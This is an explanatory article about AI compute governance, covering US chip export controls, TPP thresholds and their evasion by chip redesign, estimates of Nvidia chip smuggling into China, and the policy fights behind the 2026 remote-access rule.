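# Who should work on compute governance: officials, policy researchers, cloud providers and technical experts

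## What compute governance is and who does it

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is short for computing power, and the hardware is the AI chip, a processor specialized for training AI models (the stage at which a model learns from data) or for running them afterwards. Data centers hold thousands of these chips, such as Nvidia's H100. A government that controls who may buy, hold or rent them has some control over who can build powerful AI. Most of the examples here are from the United States, because American companies design the leading chips and the US government requires permission to export many of them. Officials share the work of compute governance with researchers, company compliance staff, cloud providers and engineers.

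### Why governments regulate chips

The other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and finished models, are hard to restrict because they are information and easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, and the paper bases the case for regulating them on four properties. First, large collections of chips are easy to detect, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Second, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Third, anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Fourth, few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm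 ASML builds.

In practice, AI chips can be counted at least roughly. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from financial reports and analysts' figures, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

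The number of chips required is also why regulators look at training first. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. Few organizations can assemble enough chips to train such a model, but very many can assemble enough to run one.

### Where the reasoning is weaker

Researchers keep finding ways to train models to the same ability with fewer operations, and Barnett cites estimates of the reduction that run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years at the low rate, or about three in two years at the high rate. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models of any given year will still come from whoever has the most compute, so long as adding compute keeps improving models. That is a good answer to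 worries about which country or company leads, but a poor one to worries about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, because the compute needed to reach that point only falls.

Developers can also use computing power after training, by letting the finished model work longer on each question. This gives better answers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats it as a separate way around any limit on training compute. How serious this gap is depends on how much extra computing dangerous results take. If they take a great deal, Barnett notes, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and a government could already be watching those.

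New chips come from a handful of factories, but those already sold sit in other people's buildings, sometimes with false or missing paperwork. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, the smuggled chips are less than 1 percent of the world's stock, but they match the upper number that Barnett gives for training a leading model. Even a small share of the world's chips could therefore be enough to train one, though smugglers would have to get the chips to a single user.

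Relying on a small number of suppliers also has a limit, because denying chips to a country creates a market for other suppliers. Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Over the preceding year, however, the Chinese company Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes the change to a pause in official Nvidia exports after Washington tightened its controls.

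### The basic terms

An *export control* is a law that requires government permission, called a *license*, before certain goods or technology go to certain places, users or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers controls on AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Licenses often carry conditions, and BIS decides how readily to grant them. In January 2026, for example, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

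The US *Entity List* names foreign parties to which companies can't export without a license, which the government usually refuses. *Diversion* is the movement of a legally exported chip to a forbidden place, user or use. To prevent it, companies do *know-your-customer (KYC) checks*, in which they look into who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Officials may also do an *end-use check*, before or after shipment, to verify that a buyer is genuine and uses the goods as declared.

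*Remote access* means using chips in someone else's data center over a network, usually by renting them. For years BIS advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how a November 2026 rule changed that for large rentals to Chinese companies. *Verification* means gathering evidence that lets one party confirm that another is keeping a rule or agreement.

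Export rules also need a line between the chips that require a license and the rest. The main US measure is *total processing performance*, or TPP, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies.

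NVIDIA lists the H100's speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero, and the speed halves without it, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains. US law counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The strictest category of control starts at a TPP of 4,800, so the H100 is at more than three times that threshold. Because the formula includes bit length, a seller can't avoid the controls by switching number formats. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same.

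### The tasks and who does them

Compute governance involves eight kinds of work. Researchers study the chip trade and propose measures. Officials and legislators write rules, and licensing officers apply them to particular sales. Chip sellers check their buyers, and cloud providers oversee the customers who rent computing power. Inspectors and investigators look for chips that have been diverted. Engineers build technical checks into chips or around them. If countries ever agree on limits, somebody will have to verify that each side keeps to them.

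The order is more logical than chronological, since researchers have to start again whenever a rule becomes outdated, but it shows where each job depends on another. A licensing officer who approves a sale relies on what the exporter found out about the buyer. If the exporter asked nothing, the officer's approval is based on a form the buyer filled in, and an inspector may be the first to discover that the buyer's address is an empty office.

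| Task | Who does it | Power they hold | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Think tanks, universities, government analysts | None in law; they persuade | Company accounts, sales estimates, satellite images, interviews | Confidential sales, license files, most smuggling |
| Write rules | Legislators, BIS and other departments | They make binding law | Industry comments, company data, intelligence reports | How sellers and buyers will adapt |
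| License | BIS licensing officers, with other departments | Approve, refuse or attach conditions | The named buyer, the quantity, the stated use | What happens after delivery, unless someone reports it |
| Check buyers | Compliance staff at chip and server companies | Ask for documents; refuse a sale | Orders, ownership papers, delivery addresses | Hidden owners, later resale |
| Oversee rentals | Cloud providers | Suspend a customer at once | Identity, bills, number of chips and hours, power and network use | The customer's code and data; its rentals elsewhere |
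| Inspect and investigate | Export control officers (BIS staff posted abroad), BIS agents, customs, prosecutors | Visit sites, seize goods, bring charges, within their jurisdiction | Chips present on the day, shipping and bank records | Sites that refuse entry; chips moved after the visit |
| Build technical checks | Chip designers, security engineers, outside testers | Decide what a chip can report or block | Signals from equipped chips | Older chips without the function; tampering that nobody foresaw |
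| Verify agreements | Diplomats, inspectors, intelligence agencies | Whatever the agreement grants, plus their own intelligence work | Declared data centers and their declared uses | Hidden data centers, closed military sites |

The officials with the strongest legal powers often have the least direct view of how chips are used. A cloud provider can see within minutes that a customer has rented thousands of chips, and can cut the customer off, but has little commercial reason to investigate. BIS can forbid the rental but may never learn of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that the law make cloud providers intermediaries that keep records and check customers on the government's behalf, much as banks do to combat money laundering. Research on compute governance is instead short of people. In mid-2023, the 80,000 Hours career guide *AI hardware*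 counted a few dozen specialists at most.

### Three aims that need different staff

People use the phrase "compute governance" for at least three projects, and someone good at one may be of little use to another.

US export controls on China are meant to keep chips from a rival state. For this purpose, where a chip is and who benefits from it matter more than what it computes. The work suits licensing officers, trade lawyers, investigators who can trace shell companies, and compliance staff who can read a Chinese or Malaysian company register, since they are up against people who are actively hiding. Even when a sale is lawful, the buyer may have to do some of the screening. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) explains that under the January 2026 policy, the importer in China must screen its own customers, including those who would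 use the chips remotely.

Overseeing large training runs at home is a more ordinary kind of regulation, because the companies are known and courts can reach them. Regulators look at the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas TPP measures the speed of one chip. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. An H100 working at 30 percent of its 16-bit speed does about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the EU threshold in roughly 39 days. Regulatory staff need to understand how companies train models and how to audit claims about that training, but at present they mostly rely on what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain has set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers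 report. President Biden introduced the US reporting duty by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An international agreement raises the standard of proof because the evidence has to convince a government that suspects the other side of cheating and distrusts its chip makers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks: checking that the declared uses of large data centers are accurate, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The first requires hardware security engineers and cryptographers, the second requires inspectors and intelligence officers, and both require diplomats who can negotiate access. Much of the equipment does not exist yet, and Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

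Officials who succeed at the first aim may make the third harder to achieve. Export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a separate supply chain would reduce how much anyone can govern through compute.

### Objections

Some critics object to the surveillance because records of what people compute can expose private life and trade secrets, and a government that collects them may leak them. Defenders reply that the rules need only cover computing on an industrial scale. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations, the general US reporting threshold at the time, would cost at least $100 million in rented computing, far beyond the means of ordinary individuals. Heim and colleagues add that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to show how much computing a customer used and whether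 it was training a model, without opening the customer's files. The argument about scale holds today but will weaken as training gets cheaper. A government that wants to keep covering models of the same capability will have to lower its threshold, and each reduction will bring in smaller users.

Concentrated power is a harder problem. An authority that can ration chips or switch them off can favor its friends and cripple its opponents, and large companies may capture it. Adding government control is risky even though computing power is already concentrated. The usual proposals are legal safeguards and regular review of what the rules cover. Baker and colleagues also propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These designs are sensible, but they have had little testing against a government determined to abuse its authority.

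The remaining worry is geopolitical tension, since a country that cannot buy chips may treat the denial as a hostile act and compete harder. Supporters of export controls generally accept this risk in order to slow a rival's military. Baker and colleagues see a possible way to reduce it. If the United States could reliably verify how buyers use exported chips, it could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules on use, and American companies could sell more. That depends on engineers, whose most promising verification devices have not yet been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

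## Policy researchers and the evidence for new rules

Officials need to know where chips are going before they can write sensible rules about them. Much of the work of finding out falls to researchers at think tanks (organizations that study policy and try to influence it), universities and nonprofits, who have more time for it than officials do. BIS's enforcement budget shrank in real terms even after the agency took on large new controls on Russia and on AI chips in 2022, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

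Some policy researchers track where AI compute goes. Epoch AI combines customs records with production data, and in *Geopolitics of AI* it estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Other researchers test whether a proposal could work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated the cost of checking the location of exported chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the IAPS figures as less than $1 million for the software update, plus 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year in total, which is small compared with a trade worth billions.

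Researchers also draft options for officials to choose from. The CNAS paper ends with six, including rewards for whistleblowers and a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands. How badly the government needs any of them depends on how many chips smugglers are moving, which nobody has counted directly.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, published on April 29, 2026, Isabel Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval), with a median of 660,000. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

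An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed. By Epoch AI's figures, one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one. In actual chips, the median is 466,000 and the range is 211,000 to 1.1 million.

Juniewicz estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, once from diversion outside China and once from resale inside it. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

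Juniewicz listed the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at its sites. The 50,000 "missing" chips are the difference between these two counts, which doesn't show where the chips went.

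The model therefore varies the Supermicro figure from half to all of the alleged amount, and the Megaspeed figure from zero to all of it. It then subtracts about 20 percent for false or exaggerated reports and divides by the share of smuggling that has come to light, which Juniewicz assumed to be about 25 percent. Epoch AI ran this as a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, but a rough version with middle values fits in a table.

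| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Supermicro: three-quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: half of 111,000 | 56,000 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Total, less 20 percent for bad reports | 153,000 |
| If 80 percent of smuggling has come to light | 190,000 |
| If 25 percent has | 610,000 |
| If 10 percent has | 1.5 million |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly the whole range. It also has the least evidence behind it of any input. Juniewicz based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect roughly 25 and 33 percent of cases respectively, and argued that catching one repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI gives it as 10 to 80 percent in the main text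 and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Juniewicz assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. Neither extreme is likely, but they show how quickly uncertainty grows when two uncertain numbers are multiplied. After an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers, and a similar calculation for 2025, the median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents and the range is 230,000 to 2.3 million.

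Juniewicz then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but this is fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Several cases appear in both lists, and much of the evidence comes from the same newspapers, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

Even so, the study is good evidence that smuggling is a large business. Its range of estimates is too wide to show which remedy officials need. If the low estimate is right, most of the smuggling has already led to an indictment or an investigation, and more prosecutions might be enough. If the high estimate is right, smuggling brings more compute into China than legal trade does, and BIS would need some way to track chips after their sale.

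### Do other estimates confirm it?

Other estimates are similar. The CNAS paper gives Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents overall. These estimates only partly confirm each other, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Juniewicz took the assumptions about dealers largely from the CNAS model. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also commented on the Epoch AI study. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

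Trade records are more useful evidence here. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared China's and Malaysia's records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap of $3.2 billion is hard to dismiss, although customs records can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit.

Counts based on documents are far lower. The nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS (2026) warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because they include only chips explicitly named in the available records.

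At the other extreme, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. That could mean 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Both numbers are above the top of Epoch AI's range for chips, but SemiAnalysis didn't publish its conversion from chips to power, so outsiders can't check how it reached its estimate.

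Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of systems released by DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies. DePue found traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The traces are evidence of which chips the companies used, but they can't show where the chips were. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the companies could have used them in a data center outside China without necessarily breaking the law.

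### How bad numbers do harm

Careful estimates often lose their caveats when they are reported to the public. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reported Epoch AI's range as 290,000 to 1.6 million "advanced Nvidia GPUs", which mistakes a measure of speed for a count of chips and overstates the upper end by about half. Fernholz credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips, nearly double the highest figure in the April study. A legislator who repeats either number gives opponents an easy way to discredit the whole case.

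Researchers make mistakes too. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a catch-all category, which had inflated its estimate of the world's AI compute by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The error was only 5 percent of the world total but exceeded the median estimate of all AI compute smuggled into China. Epoch AI disclosed it in its public *Changelog* (2026), as a research group should, but anyone who had already copied the old figure may never have seen the correction.

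False precision is harder to correct, because the number itself may be right. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. An aide who writes only "10 percent" in a memo leaves out the range, which is the most important information. A costly tracking system would be hard to justify if the share were 1 percent but might be urgent if it were 40 percent.

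Badly chosen thresholds cause more direct damage because companies design products around them. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* recounts that soon after the first US chip controls in October 2022, Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers that fell just below the threshold.

### How research reaches policy

Showing that research caused a rule is much harder than finding research that came before it. A good test case began in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide licensing requirements from the last days of the Biden administration. The announcement cast doubt on whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a license to buy advanced chips. On Friday, May 29, 2026, an unsigned paper about the loophole circulated in Washington. That Sunday, BIS published guidance stating that it would enforce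 the license requirement.

Reuters reporters had seen the paper and learned the order of events from people familiar with the matter (*US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The unusual weekend timing suggests that BIS at least moved faster because of the paper. But the agency may already have been drafting the guidance, and it explained that it had "received questions" about the requirement (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026).

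Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council (NSC), pointed out the same day that the guidance left another gap, because chip factories such as TSMC's no longer had to make extra checks that their customers weren't fronts for Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule on renting compute closed that gap as well, as McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, explains in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Again, the record shows only that the rule came after he pointed out the gap. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the NSC with writing the rule and mentions no outside research.

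Dates can rule out some claims that a paper inspired a bill. The CNAS paper recommended location checks and whistleblower rewards on June 11, 2025, but senators from both parties had introduced a whistleblower bill in April, and Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, in May. The paper can't have inspired either bill. Older work might have, such as IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, which mapped smuggling routes and proposed six countermeasures when smuggling was still limited. But a resemblance between a report and a bill is weak evidence of influence, because legislators' staff, researchers and companies talk to one another and several of them may have the same idea.

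Testimony provides a clearer record of what evidence reached legislators. In written evidence to the House science committee, Gregory Allen described eight smuggling networks whose members had spoken to journalists at The Information, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. The record doesn't show that this evidence changed any votes.

People also carry knowledge between government and research. McGuire and Julian Gewirtz, who ran China policy at the NSC and is now at Columbia University, both went from writing policy to criticizing it. McGuire's criticism of the November rule reflects that experience. The rule covers computing rented to Chinese companies abroad but not inside the United States, so McGuire expects the companies to move their rentals from Malaysia to Northern Virginia. Former officials have loyalties too, and McGuire was partly praising the return of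 a rule that the Biden administration had written.

### The skills involved

These examples require an unusual mix of skills. A researcher who reads DePue's analysis needs to know enough about training to judge whether a chip leaves a detectable pattern in a model. Someone who studies shipping records has to know that chips may travel from Taiwan to Vietnam for testing, so an odd route isn't proof of smuggling. Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, noticed that Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in one category had more than quadrupled in a year, to $1.87 billion in March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that the category was "computer systems", which is much broader than AI servers. The jump was worth investigating, but it didn't establish that chips were being smuggled.

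Legal detail matters just as much. When the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, McGuire objected that the listing lacked a designation extending the ban to foreign-made goods, and so would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. But a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, and BIS will presumably refuse Megaspeed a license because of the listing. On that reading, the gap is much smaller than McGuire suggested.

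The researcher then has to explain all this to a legislator's aide who may have ten minutes and no technical training. 80,000 Hours considers the ability to do this one of the most useful skills in the field, and often more important than being at the research frontier. Sometimes the researcher has to lower expectations. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim describes policymakers who love the idea of controls built into hardware and have to be told how poor computer security is.

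### Who pays for the research

A few donors and experts can have a lot of influence in a field this small. 80,000 Hours, which steers people toward jobs in AI policy, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that also funds work on AI risk. Transformer's article on location checks quotes an expert from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and discloses that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. The article's main expert is Grunewald, who works at IAPS, co-wrote the CNAS estimate and commented on Epoch AI's estimate. None of this is improper, but a reader who sees the same argument in four places may mistake it for four independent opinions.

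The researchers' best defense is that others can check their work. CNAS lists its donors, and Grunewald and Fist published the code for their model. Much of the evidence comes from prosecutors, customs offices and newspapers, which don't depend on these donors.

Industry has its own interests. Nvidia still maintained in July 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although Singapore had charged three men that February in a case the media linked to Nvidia chips. According to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, an Nvidia spokesperson accused the AI company Anthropic of telling "tall tales" when it warned of large smuggling operations. Nvidia earns money from selling chips, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want them. Trade associations called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "burdensome"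 and asked for a technical review first. Their members would bear the cost, but they also know the engineering, and a review is a fair request.

Government money doesn't remove the problem either. The US government provides most of the funding for C4ADS, whose findings support stricter enforcement of US controls.

Disclosure does little about assumptions that nearly everyone in the field shares. Most research on smuggling is about how to keep advanced chips from China more effectively, on the assumption that the United States should do so. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access. The historian Chris Miller saw the White House moving toward protecting American companies' market share instead. To choose between those aims, officials also need estimates of lost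 sales and of how quickly Chinese companies would replace American chips, which a better count of smuggled chips can't provide.

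## Writing the rules

In the United States, the president chooses between those aims, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turns the choice into law. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The matching rule came 36 days later, according to the BIS *News and Updates* page. Its drafters had to settle details such as how many chips could be sold, and they capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number going to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

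### From an aim to a draft

Security and intelligence staff describe the threat. When BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it said it was responding to concerns raised by "open-source reporting, public comments, and the intelligence community" (quoted in Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). Intelligence staff can withhold classified evidence that would support a rule, though they can't veto one.

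Chip engineers look for a measurable property that separates the chips the government worries about from the rest. They can't veto a draft, and it can go out without their seeing it. Government lawyers look for a statute that authorizes the rule, and if they find none, they can stop the draft unless a political superior decides to take the risk.

Economists estimate what the rule would cost American companies and how soon foreign rivals would replace them. The companies have better figures, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes public comments late. The main chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2026 were all *interim final rules*, which BIS put into force without waiting for comments. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is one example. The rule on renting computing power took effect on November 19, 2026, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027, as National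 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. The Export Control Reform Act allows this by exempting BIS from the usual duty to hear comments first.

Well-connected companies therefore comment early and in private. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported that industry might see a draft of the rental rule as soon as September. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies about the proposed license terms for the H200, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (Seattle Chinese Times, 2026). It is unclear whether their advice changed the terms.

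Companies outside these conversations can be surprised by new rules. The November rule made it harder for factories to ship advanced chips for designers that BIS hasn't cleared, and designers based in Israel don't qualify for one of the two routes to clearance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for any of these designers that BIS had not already approved. The two-month comment period may lead to a fix, but the rule is already in force.

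No company has a formal veto, but some can reach the president. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling weaker chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers, as Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*.

### Why the limit needs engineers

In October 2022 BIS began to require a license to export a chip to China if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The condition on data speed made sense because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to one another, so slow connections leave fast chips idle. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a data speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

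But the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a seller could avoid it by changing a chip to miss one of them. Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, cut its data speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100 to make the H800. The lost speed mattered less than the drafters must have hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to keep the chips running despite the slower connections.

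BIS took a year to close the gap. The October 2023 rule dropped data speed as a criterion and made a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to restrict a chip, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. It also added a measure called *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The drafters expected buyers to try evading the rule by replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into four, each piece would have had a TPP of about 3,950, which is under the limit. But each piece would also have had a quarter of the area, so its density would still have been 19.4. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would have covered each piece.

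BIS also created what lawyers call a "gray zone" for chips that stay under the strict limits but still seem to defeat the rule's purpose. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that exporters had to notify BIS before shipping such chips, and that BIS could restrict them later. The zone started at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

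| Nvidia chip | TPP | Data speed to other chips (GB per second) | Performance density | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | License |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | License | License |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The H20 calculated more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model, and neither rule covered it. In April 2025, instead of relying on general limits, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license.

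Officials can restrict a chip quickly by naming it in a letter to the seller, but the seller gets no warning and has no published limit to design for. A published threshold is fairer, but it encourages the seller to build a chip just below it. Officials will probably keep using both. They would benefit most from an engineer who reads each draft as Nvidia's designers will, looking for the specification they could change while making the chip only slightly less useful to customers.

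### Who holds the pen

The November 2026 rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", came out of an open dispute in the cabinet over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Caputo and Curi interviewed six people with knowledge of the discussions. They reported that Trump approved action against suspected diversion three times, in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick and the Commerce under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, delayed it each time. Lutnick reportedly warned the president that the controls would start a trade war with China. The department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

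The anonymous officials are on one side of the dispute, so they aren't neutral witnesses, but Bessent confirmed the delay on the record. "Commerce has the pen," he told CNBC on November 13. He said that Treasury had pushed for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List and that the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative agreed (Associated Press, in Boston 25 News, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

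A committee of several departments decides additions to the Entity List by majority vote, so under the rules Commerce shouldn't be able to block a listing alone. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result, so it can delay a listing for a long time by acting slowly. The other departments then have to appeal to the president, and appeal again when nothing happens.

Two days after Bessent's remark, BIS released the rental rule, saying it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. An agency rarely disowns its own regulation like this, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of how divided the government was over issuing the rule. Despite this wording, Commerce staff very likely wrote a good deal of it. The rule runs to 132 pages, and a draft seems to have existed by August. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing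 Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing the rule and that it might help the department answer its critics.

So the Treasury and the NSC, with the president's support, could force Commerce to issue a rule, but they couldn't issue it themselves. They also depend on Commerce to implement it. For example, data centers that already supply a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, but the rule doesn't define the phrase. A&O Shearman guesses in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that it includes anything above the rule's main limit. BIS staff, including any who opposed the rule, will have to settle such questions.

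Commerce can also extend the rule's special license requirement beyond the first five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). It has to consult either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, and Marco Rubio currently holds both posts.

### Does the law allow it?

The Export Control Reform Act gives Commerce power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power involves none of these, as BIS used to advise. BIS now claims it already had power over cloud services, but it earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to grant that power. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, but it hasn't become law. A data center's lawyer will ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had the power.

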